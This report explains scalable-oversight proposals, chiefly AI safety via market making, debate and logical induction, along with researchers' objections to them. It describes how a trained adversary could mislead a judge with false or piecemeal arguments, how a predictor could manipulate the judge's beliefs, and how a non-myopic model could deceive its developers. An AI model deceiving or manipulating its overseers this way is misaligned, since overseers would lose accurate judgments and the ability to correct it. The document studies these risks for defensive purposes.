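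Suppose the question is whether Bali is the better holiday, and the predictor starts by forecasting that the judge will end up at 60%. The adversary writes that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the forecast drops to 10%. It then writes that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the forecast rises to 70%. Nothing else moves the forecast, and the judge also settles on 70%. The adversary is rewarded 0.5 for the first shift and 0.6 for the second. The predictor's log losses for its three forecasts, using natural logarithms, are 0.63, 1.64 and 0.61, so next time it would minimize its loss by forecasting 70% before either argument appears. Here a single adversary wrote both arguments, whereas in debate each side has its own debater.

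After training, developers deploy the predictor and discard the adversary. Hubinger did not expect the adversary to be much use by then, because the predictor keeps learning to account for the adversary's output.

For open-ended questions, the predictor gives a probability distribution over all the texts the judge might write as a final answer. Its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the judge's actual answer. The adversary's loss becomes −KL(M(Q_(t+1)) ‖ M(Q_t)), where Q_t is the question plus the arguments so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the earlier forecast predicts answers drawn from the later one. Hubinger thought this version might improve on debate because the adversary can argue for any position that might convince the judge, while two debaters present only the two most convincing positions.

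### The market analogy

The adversary corresponds to an unusual kind of trader, one who can change the outcome of the event in the market. Suppose shares in a claim cost p, and a trader has a budget B that is too small to move the price. The trader can do something that changes the claim's probability from p to q. If q is higher than p, the trader buys B/p shares and expects to get back qB/p. If q is lower, the trader buys B/(1 − p) shares that pay 1 if the claim is false, and expects (1 − q)B/(1 − p). The best available return is therefore

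B · max(q/p, (1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which grows as q moves away from p in either direction.

When the claim is "the judge will end up believing X", the trader's actions are arguments. If such traders are active and the price doesn't change, it must already reflect every argument they could make. Hubinger calls the predictor a market maker and the adversary a trader in this sense.

The adversary's simple loss gives it much less reason than a real trader would have to look for small doubts about near-certain claims. Suppose a price stands at 0.99 and an argument would lower the judge's belief to 0.98. Shares that pay if the claim is false cost 0.01 and would now be worth 0.02, so a trader would double their money. The adversary scores 0.01 for the same argument, and would score thirty times as much by moving another forecast from 0.6 to 0.9. This matters for oversight because only small doubts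 separated honest from dishonest claims at the bottom of Barnes and Christiano's argument trees.

A stable price means that the adversary has found no further argument that would change the predictor's forecast of the judge's conclusion. The claim could still be false, since the adversary may have missed an argument or the judge may be wrong in a way that no argument would correct. A stable price also doesn't show that either model believes the claim. If the price settles at 0.5, the judge may end up undecided, or may end up certain when the predictor can't predict which way.

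Some questions would also take a person very long to settle. One commenter on Hubinger's post imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still debate. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast the judge's opinion at that point, which may depend more on the judge's background and temperament than on the arguments. Hubinger intended training to continue until the forecast converges. He could not say what a deployed predictor would do with a question that takes longer to converge than any in its training, since that depends on how neural networks generalise. He guessed that the model would try to deceive its developers if they simply scaled up the methods of the time.

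### How large a problem the judge can settle

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that market making would handle much smaller problems than debate. A debate judge only has to say which of two arguments is better, while a judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments themselves, without trusting whoever wrote them. Shah compared debate to PSPACE and market making to NP, the class of problems in which every correct "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. The adversary can supply the proof, but the judge has to check all of it.

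Shah's example was adding up N numbers when each argument can include only two numbers and their sum. Debaters can keep halving the list, as in the earlier example about counting primes, so they need only about log N steps. In market making, the adversary has to go through all the additions, because the judge has no reason to believe an unsupported total for half the list. For a million numbers, that means about a million arguments, compared with about 20 in debate.

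Hubinger answered that the adversary should be able to cite the predictor's other forecasts. The judge announces in advance that only two kinds of argument will count:

- The sum of a list with one number in it is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor gives x for the first half and y for the second half, and x + y = z.

A predictor is unexploitable if no argument of either kind would change any of its answers. Hubinger proved by induction that an unexploitable predictor gets every sum right. If the predictor gave a wrong answer for a list with one number, the adversary could change its answer by pointing to the number itself. If the predictor is right about every list shorter than n, its answers for the two halves of a list of length n are correct, and the judge can add them. If it gave any total other than their sum, the adversary could cite the two halves and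 change its answer. So the predictor is right about lists of length n too, and the judge can read off the answer at once, however long the list is.

Suppose the predictor says the list 3, 5, 2, 8 adds up to 20. If it gives 8 and 10 for the two halves, the adversary cites those sums and the judge moves to 18. If it gives 8 and 12, the total looks consistent, but the adversary can attack the 12 when the predictor is asked to add 2 and 8. An error can persist only by moving to a shorter list, and eventually it reaches a number that the judge can see. Prover-estimator debate links its probabilities in a similar way.

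Shah doubted that training could reach that point. The judge has to trust forecasts that nobody has checked, and early in training many of them will be wrong. The adversary can cite a wrong one, and the predictor then learns from the judge's verdict as if the verdict were right. Another commenter pointed out that the chance of a mistake somewhere in the chain grows with the size of the problem. Adding 1,024 numbers by repeatedly halving the list involves 2,047 lists, counting the single numbers. If the predictor has an independent 99.9% chance of being right about each list, it will be right about all of them only about 13% of the time.

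### Prices that support each other

Shah's other objection was that citations can be circular. The adversary might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. These mistakes are obvious, but Shah asked readers to imagine much longer equations, where the judge can check that one follows from the other but can't check either on its own. If those are the only arguments the judge can follow, both wrong answers are stable. The list-adding proof avoids this because each citation is about a shorter list, so a chain of citations can't return to its starting point.

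Hubinger thought that, for any claim a computer could settle, the judge could in theory always insist on arguments that lead to smaller questions. Shah replied that no real judge would manage this, and compared it to saying that a person could in theory write down a perfect reward for everything they want. Another commenter hoped that correct answers would spread from simple questions to harder ones during training, because a judge who knows that a half-trained predictor is better at simple questions would give more weight to arguments that cite them. The adversary could then refute a circular argument by working forward from an easier case. The commenter admitted that this is less natural outside computation, where it may not be clear which question is simpler, and Shah agreed that this was the real problem.

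Circular arguments may be easier to catch in debate. Shah, who said he had barely thought about it, noted that a debate shows a whole path down the argument, so an opponent can point out when it returns to an earlier claim. A market-making argument may show only one link and the price it rests on. Debate has the same problem if the circle is longer than the debate. Shah also said that circularity might not matter much in practice, because a true claim usually has many independent arguments, which are unlikely to all fail in a way that supports the same wrong answer.

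In theory, price citations greatly extend what market making can do. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) replaces the list of numbers with the steps of a computer program. The judge can check one step and accepts two kinds of argument. One is that the next step ends the program with a given answer. The other is that the next step leaves the computer in a certain state, from which the predictor predicts a given answer. If the predictor is right about every computation with fewer than n steps to go, it must also be right about those with n.

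The computer's memory may be too large for the judge to read, so this version lets arguments contain pointers, which refer to texts of any length without copying them out. With pointers, market making can answer every question that a computer can settle in finite time (the class R). Without pointers, the adversary can still cite the predictor's answers about single moments and single places in memory, identified by number. Even if a program takes exponentially many steps, the number of any one step is short enough to write down, so market making can solve the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time (the class EXP). According to Hubinger, ordinary debate can solve the problems in PSPACE, which EXP contains, and debate with cross-examination can solve those in the larger class NEXP. He gives all of these as lower bounds.

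So Shah's comparison with NP holds if the judge relies only on arguments that can be checked from start to finish, and Hubinger's results hold if the judge can also rely on the predictor's other answers. But the proof for R uses a very fragile kind of argument, because a program that runs for a million steps produces a chain of a million prices, and an error in any of them can pass all the way up. Prover-estimator debate gives an honest prover almost no reward for a chain like that. Hubinger avoids the difficulty by assuming that training reaches the lowest possible loss. A commenter on the complexity post objected that no physical machine could solve such hard problems, so no real predictor would ever reach that point, and arguments about the optimum would not show that a real one is safe. Shah replied that real models won't be optimal, but it is still useful to know what would happen if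 they were.

### Releasing information in pieces

While working on the proposal, Hubinger discovered that it resembled an older one by Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar". Grace proposed paying a liar each time their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano eventually decided that this could not work, because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more money.

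The same trick would work against the predictor. Suppose its forecast is 0.5 and a single document would leave the judge certain. Releasing the document moves the forecast to 0 or 1 and earns the adversary 0.5. If the adversary first releases a hint that is right three times out of four, the forecast moves to 0.75 or 0.25, which earns 0.25. The document then moves it by another 0.25 if the hint was right and by 0.75 if it was misleading, for an average of 0.375. The total is now 0.625, and with enough hints it can grow without limit.

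Hubinger's defence is to make the adversary myopic, so that it cares only about the reward for its current argument. A myopic adversary compares a reward of 0.25 for the hint with 0.5 for the document and releases the document. The loss for open-ended questions also helps, because if the predictor is well calibrated, the KL rewards for the hint and the document add up to an average of log 2 (about 0.69), the same as the document earns alone. An adversary that plans ahead could still gain extra reward against a badly calibrated predictor by pushing the forecast back and forth.

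Hubinger counts the need for myopia in market making's favour, because he thinks nearly every training scheme needs some form of it. A debater must care only about the current debate, or it might behave well during training so that developers deploy it, and then pursue other goals. To check this, an inspector would have to work out how far ahead the model plans and whether that extends past the end of the debate. Market making needs models that don't plan beyond the current step. Hubinger expects that to be considerably easier to verify, since the inspector only has to detect whether the model does any planning over several steps.

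### An adversary that acts at random

Shah's most serious doubt was whether the truth is a stable outcome of training. In his example, the question is how many of N coins landed heads. Both models can see every coin, but the judge sees only the ones the adversary shows, one per argument. The judge counts the heads shown so far and assumes half of the remaining coins are heads.

Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 600 of them heads, and time for ten arguments. The judge's estimate of the number of heads starts at 500. If the adversary shows ten coins at random, about six will be heads. The judge adds those six to half of the remaining 990 coins and ends up at about 501. The predictor's best forecast is 501, although it can see that the answer is 600. Each coin moves the judge's answer by half a head, and the forecast by about as much, so the adversary earns something at every step. As long as the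 adversary keeps choosing at random, the predictor can never learn to forecast the final answer exactly.

Shah suspected that the truthful outcome could be unstable even with enough time to show every coin. Hubinger hopes the adversary would reveal them all, so the predictor would learn to state the true count at the start and the adversary would get no reward. But the adversary could instead sometimes show a random coin and sometimes show nothing, making the judge's final count depend on chance. Even a predictor that has adapted to this adversary can't foresee the count, so the adversary keeps getting rewarded. Shah pointed out that this strategy is rewarded at every step, so the adversary doesn't have to plan ahead to prefer it.

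Hubinger replied that such an adversary would not be myopic in the sense he meant. A myopic adversary should choose the best argument against the predictor as it is, without considering how its own behavior has shaped the predictor in training. Under this definition, an adversary that faces a truthful predictor gains nothing by acting at random.

But if the predictor states the true count whatever the adversary does, every argument earns the adversary zero, including the one that shows all the coins. Nothing in its loss then keeps it revealing them. If it gradually starts withholding some, the judge's answers become less accurate, and the predictor has to follow them. Shah guessed that even with unlimited data and model capacity, training would not converge on the truth in this example. Hubinger accepted that a myopic training method would only avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour and would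 not guarantee the right one.

Debate has an advantage here because it is a zero-sum game, and Shah thought one could prove that training by self-play converges to an equilibrium in such games. Market making is not zero-sum, because the two models' losses don't cancel out. Debate still has to reach its equilibrium in practice, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists this among the claims a developer would have to defend. There is little experimental evidence on whether market making reaches its equilibrium. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes built a toy version without the training steps. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues prompted existing models to play the two roles and did not examine deceptive traders.

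### Arguments that mislead the judge

A commenter named Ofer described an adversary whose first argument moves the judge's belief as far as possible from the predictor's first forecast and persuades the judge not to read anything else. Later arguments then change nothing, so the forecast is stable from the second round on. Once the predictor has learned to predict this, the forecast is stable from the start. In another commenter's version, the judge obeys an instruction to run out of the room.

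Ofer added that debate seems to have the same problem. A developer could make sure that the judge reads every argument, but an argument that leaves the judge unwilling to take later ones seriously would have much the same effect as keeping the judge from reading them.

An adversary can also win with an ordinary argument that is false and persuasive. In the list-adding example, it might claim to have picked two of the 100 numbers at random and found 20 and 30, which suggests a total of about 2,500. In fact it chose two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. Shah noted that if this moves the judge even slightly, the adversary has a reason to say it. Hubinger answered that the adversary stops gaining from the lie if some later argument would undo it, because the predictor will learn to expect the correction. Shah replied that this works only if the correction fits within the length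 of the exchange. Hubinger then suggested that the adversary could cite the predictor's forecast of whether the judge should believe the argument, which brings back the problem of trusting forecasts that nobody has checked.

This defence works only if false arguments have convincing rebuttals and true ones do not. Demski (2020) examined this assumption for debate in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He supposed that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. But good arguments may have pseudo-defeaters, bad objections that convince the judge at first. If every argument has one, an exchange can go on indefinitely, with the judge's belief swinging back and forth. After a discussion with Shah, Demski accepted that the judge then could not tell honest play from dishonest play.

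Demski proposed scoring each step of a debate separately. A player gets 1 point for an apparently decisive rebuttal and loses 2 if the opponent then appears to rebut it. By his rough estimate, honest players would tend to win if convincing lies were more than twice as hard to produce as true refutations. Market making has no such penalty. If the adversary raises the forecast by 0.4 with a lie and then lowers it by 0.4 by exposing the lie, it earns 0.8. Only the predictor's growing ability to anticipate the exposure discourages lying.

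To make lies more likely to be exposed, Hubinger borrowed cross-examination from debate. At each step, the adversary can question a saved copy of itself from the previous step, or use transparency tools to inspect how the copy produced its argument. A myopic adversary has no reason to protect its earlier self, so if it finds a lie, it tells the judge. The forecast then returns to roughly where it was before the lie, and the adversary is rewarded for the whole move. The predictor should gradually learn that lies get caught and stop reacting to them, after which lying earns no reward.

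Cross-examination can only expose flaws that the copy can identify, so it won't help if the adversary sincerely makes a bad argument or can't locate the argument's flaw. Hubinger also conceded that some false arguments may convince people more than any true argument, even after they have heard every possible reply. In that case, the predictor would correctly forecast the judge's mistaken belief, and the price would be stable but wrong.

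Debate has this weakness too. The 2025 safety case sketch assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. Irving (2025) notes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that both the sketch and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point.

### Forecasts that influence the judge

The predictor might manipulate the judge as well. Its loss on a yes-or-no question can be split into two parts:

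L_M,t = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p_t).

The second part measures the error in the forecast and is zero when p_t = p*. The first, H(p*) = −p* log p* − (1 − p*) log(1 − p*), measures how uncertain the judge still is at the end. Even with a perfect forecast, the predictor's loss is 0.69 if the judge ends up at 50% and 0.06 if the judge ends up at 99%. A predictor that can influence the judge therefore does better if it makes the judge certain, whichever answer the judge settles on. If the judge adopted the forecast, the predictor could reach a loss of zero on every question by always answering 0 or always answering 1.

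In the basic procedure, the judge reads only the arguments, so the predictor has little direct influence. When prices are cited, the judge also sees the predictor's forecasts, and after deployment people read and act on them. Hubinger saw the danger that forecasts could influence the beliefs they predict, and wanted a predictor that forecasts what the judge would believe if the forecast had no effect.

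*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, the patients get extra care and the prediction is far too high. If the model predicts 20%, they don't get extra care and the prediction is far too low. No prediction comes true, but the model scores best by predicting exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care, because their predicted risk isn't above the threshold, and 90% of them die.

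A model trained only to match past data won't necessarily learn to do this, but Hudson lists four ways it still could. The model might search for the prediction with the best expected score. Developers or commercial competition might select the models whose predictions come true most often. A model trained on historical data might later make predictions that affect events. Or developers might use a training method other than gradient descent.

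Hudson's remedy is to make at least two predictors compete. Each forecasts what will happen under every action the decision-maker might take, and its score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. If one predictor steers the decision-maker towards an action with more predictable results, its rivals can benefit just as much, so it gains nothing. Hudson proved that honest forecasts are an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they truly prefer. The proof assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities. In toy experiments, this kind of training could also remove manipulation a model had already learned.

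If the result also held for market making, adding a rival predictor would remove the incentive to push the judge towards certainty. But both predictors would still be forecasting the judge's opinion, so the rival would not help against an adversary whose false arguments the judge believes.

### Using the predictor as an overseer

Cross-examination applies to the adversary, but developers deploy the predictor. Hubinger therefore added another term to the predictor's loss. The judge, with the predictor's help, estimates the probability that the predictor's latest answer came from a process that is not myopic, and the loss rises with this estimate. The adversary's loss gets the same term, with the predictor again helping the judge. For this to work, the predictor's training has to include many questions about oversight. Hubinger hoped that the checks would then improve along with the predictor,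 since a better forecast of what the judge would conclude on reflection is also better advice.

The obvious weakness is that the judge relies on the predictor to decide whether the predictor is trustworthy. A predictor that has already begun to plan ahead and deceive can give misleading help. Hubinger's plan depends on detecting this when it first appears, while the predictor is still honest enough to assist, and on transparency tools good enough to show it. He said it was "still pretty unknown" whether such a combination would work.

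Market making also requires developers to keep two different models honest, whereas debate can use copies of one. Hubinger did not regard the overseer as the main advantage of his scheme, because developers could add a similar one to debate. He gave more weight to the scheme's compatibility with models that don't plan beyond a single step. But Shah's coin example suggests that this kind of myopia requires more than a limit on planning. Developers would also have to prevent training from favouring adversaries that happen to be unpredictable, even if those adversaries never look ahead.

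## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

In Hubinger's scheme the judge's final opinion settles every share, while logical induction uses proofs. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) described an algorithm that prices every sentence of a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and revises the prices each day as proofs arrive. They wanted the prices to be good long before the proofs arrived.

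Ordinary probability theory can't supply such prices. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. Under probability theory, a claim can't be less likely than something that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything. Someone reading a long argument from an AI is in a similar position, because logic may already determine whether each step is right, but nobody has checked.

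### Proofs, traders and exploitation

The market needs a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians adding computer-checked proofs to a shared database. In their standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

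A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a rule that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into orders to buy or sell shares. The program must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n can't exceed some fixed polynomial in n, such as n². It doesn't need any mathematical knowledge. For example, one simple trader buys whichever is cheaper, a sentence or its double negation, and sells the other, which makes money whether the sentence is true or false.

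Strategies also have to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price can't cause a large change in the order. This matters because some sentences are about the market itself, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 0.50". At 0.40 the sentence is true and worth buying, and at 0.60 it is false and worth selling. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50, no price would balance the market. With a continuous strategy, there must be a price in between at which the trader does neither.

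On any given day, many of a trader's shares will not have settled. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every plausible world, meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

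Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 0.50 and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has never risked more than 50. From then on every share is worth 1, so the trader is 500 ahead by day 1,000 and keeps gaining.

Traders can also profit from sentences that never settle. Suppose neither A nor B has a proof, but "A or B" does. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten of B at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least 10.

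The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and any sequence of prices that satisfies it is called a logical inductor. The criterion weakens an older test of rationality, the Dutch book argument, which says that nobody should be able to construct a set of bets that is certain to take your money. Under that test, a bookmaker can beat you just by knowing a theorem that you don't. Limiting the bookmakers to efficient programs makes the standard achievable.

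### Constructing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can generate such prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm works in four steps.

1. List all the efficient traders. The list pairs every possible program with every polynomial time limit, and a program that runs out of time on a given day makes no trade.
2. Cap their budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that shrinks its orders whenever they could take its total loss above b in some plausible world.
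3. Combine the copies into one large trader, the trading firm. The copy of trader k with budget b has its orders multiplied by 2^(−k−b).
4. Find prices for day n at which the firm's trades can gain at most 2^(−n), whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The fourth step uses a rule that raises a sentence's price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the only trades the firm might make are buying at 1 and selling at 0, neither of which can make a profit.

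For example, suppose that at price p one trader wants 0.9 − p shares and another wants 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. If their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, the price is 0.70. After weighting, the first trader buys 0.1 shares and the second sells 0.1, so the orders cancel.

The firm can never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. If one capped trader made unlimited profits, the firm would too, because all the other copies together can lose at most 2. So no efficient trader can exploit the prices. The same figures show that trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 · 2^(k+b). This limit can be very large. For trader 20 with a budget of 1, it is about six million.

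### What the prices get right

Every price in a logical inductor converges. Suppose the price of some sentence fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, making at least 0.20 per cycle while never holding more than one share. This trader would exploit the market, so the price of a sentence in a logical inductor can't keep swinging this way.

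The limiting prices are also coherent, which means they obey the laws of probability. The price of every theorem converges to 1, and the price of every refutable sentence converges to 0. If A and B can't both be true, the price of "A or B" is the sum of their prices. If the prices stayed at 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.60 for "A or B", a trader could sell "A or B", buy A and B, and make 0.10 whether or not either was true.

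Coherence in the limit would not help a judge much, because anyone who could wait that long could also wait for the proofs. The more useful results are about prices that become accurate before the proofs arrive. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Running the program on a particular input proves it for that input. If this takes one day for the first input, ten for the second, 100 for the third, and keeps growing tenfold, the proof for the tenth input takes a billion days.

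Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of the nth statement on day n nevertheless approaches 1. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever that price was below 0.95, wait for the proof, make at least 0.05 and repeat. They call this result provability induction, and it holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long the proofs are. They compare it to the mathematician Hardy checking Ramanujan's unproved claims. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

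The prices also come to reflect logical relationships between unsettled sentences. If the program's output is hard to predict, the statements that it will be 0, 1 and 2 may each have a middling price, but the three prices will add up to about 1. Likewise, if it is provable that exactly one of ten steps in an argument is false, the ten prices should total about 9, even if no efficient trader can tell which step is false. But this holds only for an endless sequence of such arguments that an efficient program can generate, and only from some unknown day onwards, so it does not guarantee anything about a single argument.

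When no efficient method can predict which statements in a sequence are true, their prices approach the fraction that are true. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could calculate the digits in time. If no efficient rule can pick out positions where 7s are more common than usual, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10. If the price stayed at 0.08, a trader who kept buying shares would gain about 0.02 on each, on average. Once the calculation for a particular digit finishes, the price of the statement about it goes to 0 or 1.

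Logical inductors are also calibrated. Among sentences priced near 0.80, the share that turn out true approaches 80%, if that share converges. It may not converge when the answers come in large groups. Suppose one digit of π determines the answer to the first question, another determines the next ten, another the next 100, and so on. A price of 0.50 is right for each question, but after a billion questions in a row turn out true, the forecasts look badly calibrated.

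Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a forecaster whose 80% claims come true too rarely can improve its record by also giving 80% to claims that are certainly true. A further theorem rules out predictable bias. If sentences are chosen by an efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, the market's average error on them goes to zero, provided the answers to earlier choices are available before it has to price the next one. This guarantee depends on prompt feedback, which human oversight often lacks.

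### How long it takes and what it costs

These results describe what happens eventually, which may take a very long time. If someone set every price in a logical inductor to 0 on day 23, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because the criterion allows any finite number of days with bad prices. The criterion therefore gives a judge no guarantee about today's price.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and give the day by which its price must have come within a given distance of 1 if the sentence is provable. You could then test whether a sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price missed any of these deadlines. If a proof existed, the search would find it. Otherwise, the price would approach some number below 1 and so miss a deadline. This would be a general test for provability,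 and logicians have known since the 1930s that no such test exists.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. To check one list of prices for 50 sentences, it has to consider about 10^15 combinations of true and false, and it may have to try a vast number of lists. Trader k also makes no trades before day k, so if traders are ordered from shorter programs to longer ones, a program only 100 bits long can't trade until about day 10^30. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to make the proofs clear, so a better version might be much faster, but it would still face the limit on predicting how long to wait.

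"Logical Induction" says that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. It compares them with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out but that resembles useful techniques for combining many forecasts. A logical inductor also can't be directed to concentrate on one question, so an overseer who wanted a price for one crucial subclaim would have to wait while the market worked on everything else.

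In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying a smaller version, with very fast traders, a limited subject and approximate methods for finding the prices. They wrote that nobody had yet tested whether this would learn logical patterns well.

### Claims that never settle

The forum post *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* points out that there is no date on which someone reveals the truth of every mathematical claim. The theorems about calibration and unpredictable sequences assume that each sentence eventually has a proof or a refutation. If a sentence never has either, its price still converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1 that is coherent with the other prices. The price can't fall to 0, because a trader could buy one share when it drops below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. These shares would cost less than 1 in total, but in some plausible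 worlds each would be worth 1. The price could still converge to 0.001 or 0.999.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, argue that this treatment depends too heavily on the chosen axioms. They would like a market to show which axioms deserve trust, perhaps through the profits of traders who use them. They also object that logical induction does not account for the structure of claims about "some" and "every". It does not specify, as probability theory would, how the price of "some number has property P" should relate to the prices for particular numbers.

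Some claims are easy to bet on. A share in "Bob will die" pays 1 when he dies. A share in "Bob is immortal" pays 1 immediately, and the holder has to pay it back if Bob dies. Claims that combine "some" and "every" are harder, such as the false claim "some number is at least as large as every number". If a market checks only the numbers up to 1,000, then up to 2,000, and so on, the claim appears true at every stage, because each range has a largest number. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that no computable payout rule can approach the right value for all claims once the language allows four alternating layers of "some" and "every".

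In their own market, a share gives its holder the right to play a game. Someone holding "some x has property P" can pick a finite list of candidates and exchange the share for one in "at least one of these has property P". Someone holding "every x has property P" has to let an opponent pick the finite list, and the claim becomes "all of these have property P". Play continues until a calculation or an observation can settle the claim. The game closely resembles recursive debate.

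No trader can exploit this market, and its prices converge. If one program could win the game for a claim against every opposing program, the claim's price approaches 1. If one program could always win for the other side, the price approaches 0. For all other claims, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh know only that the price converges. One such claim is that every computer program has a deadline after which, if it is still running, it will run forever. This is true because the deadline can be the last step for a program that stops, and any step for a program that never stops. But a player could win the game only by calculating a safe deadline for any program the opponent chose, and no algorithm can do that.

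They also warn that in a real market, if good moves take more computation for one side than for the other, traders will pay less for that side, and the price will reflect the computation needed as well as the probability. This is close to the problem of obfuscated arguments, which can be easy to write even when the flaw is very hard to find. They suggest a separate market for the programs that play the game, so that traders can see how much computation each side needs and correct for it.

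Some claims, including many about AI oversight, can't be reduced to such a game. No future observation will directly settle whether Bob committed a crime, but if he did, other events are more likely, such as investigators finding evidence against him. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave open how to run a market in such claims.

Demski's *Market Logic I* doesn't require settlement. Anything can be traded as long as its price stays between 0 and 1, and traders make money by predicting how prices will move. An outside authority may sometimes fix a price permanently, as a proof does in logical induction. But Demski argues that the market doesn't need such an authority, because a rich enough trader could have the same effect by trading against every movement in the price.

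In the sequel, *Market Logic II*, Demski works out what logic such a market would follow. Suppose G has a price of 0.60. A bet against G is then worth 0.40, and a contract for "G or not G" is worth 0.60 because it pays whichever of the two is worth more. In classical logic, "G or not G" is always true and would be worth 1, but here it reaches 1 only if the price of G goes to 0 or 1. Demski tentatively calls this a logic of vagueness, suited to informal ideas that haven't yet been made precise.

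Demski acknowledges that the posts are an unfinished sketch. They show that a market can have consistent prices without settlement, but not that those prices would be accurate. The rich trader is a serious problem for oversight. A well-informed judge could hold a price at 0.90 by trading, but so could a manipulator with the same amount of money, and someone looking only at the price couldn't tell which had happened.

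### Comparison with Hubinger's stable price

Hubinger's scheme and logical induction both aim for a price that nobody can profitably change, but they differ in who tries to change it and how.

| | Logical induction | Hubinger's market making |
|---|---|---|
| Who trades | Every efficient program, with a capped budget | One trained adversary |
| How they trade | They buy and sell shares | The adversary writes arguments |
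| What settles a share | A growing list of proofs | The judge's final opinion |
| What the judge reads | There is no judge | Every argument |
| What a stable price means | No efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk | The adversary can find no argument that moves the forecast |

The biggest difference between market making and logical induction is whether traders can influence settlement. Hubinger's adversary influences it whenever its argument changes the judge's mind. In logical induction, trading has no effect on which sentences the deductive process proves, and there is no judge for a trader to persuade with a false argument.

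That protection depends on a reliable source of proofs, which most questions about AI oversight lack. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework would also work with other streams of facts, such as the pixels from a webcam. An overseer could in principle use a human judge's rulings instead of proofs, but the prices would then forecast the judge's mistakes too, as Hubinger's predictor does.

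Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's price today approaches its own expectation of the price on a later day. If a claim's price will predictably rise to 0.90, it should already be about 0.90. Hubinger wants the predictor's forecast to have the same property, except that it should account in advance for changes in a person's mind rather than for future proofs.

Some accounts of market making blur this distinction. Gho and colleagues describe it as traders buying and selling claims according to their beliefs, with an automated market maker posting the prices. That description fits an ordinary prediction market better than Hubinger's procedure, in which nobody holds shares.

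Logical induction is a theory of reasoning with limited computing power, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not turn it into a way of supervising AI. They hoped it would help researchers relate practical systems to an ideal with known guarantees. *AI safety via market making* sets out Hubinger's scheme without mentioning logical induction. The theory is therefore an inspiration for oversight rather than a tested design. A working protocol would have to specify at least which programs may trade, who pays them, and how to settle claims that have no proof.

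## One hidden flaw under each scheme

Suppose an AI defends a false claim with an argument of 1,024 steps, all of which must hold. Exactly one step is false, each step is equally likely to be the false one, and neither the AI nor its opponent can do better than guess which it is. Ten rounds of Barnes and Christiano's logical construction produce an argument like this. Another AI defends a true claim with an argument of the same length and shape, in which every step is true. The judge can settle any single step by looking at it, but can check only a few. A patient judge could read 1,024 steps, so the number stands in for a much larger one. No published paper works through this example, so the arithmetic is original to this report and based on the rules in each paper.

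### Checking steps at random

One random check has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw, so the judge learns almost nothing from a clean result. If the judge starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound, one clean check raises that to 50.02%. Clean checks of 512 different steps raise it to 67%, and reaching 99% takes clean checks of 1,014 of the 1,024 steps.

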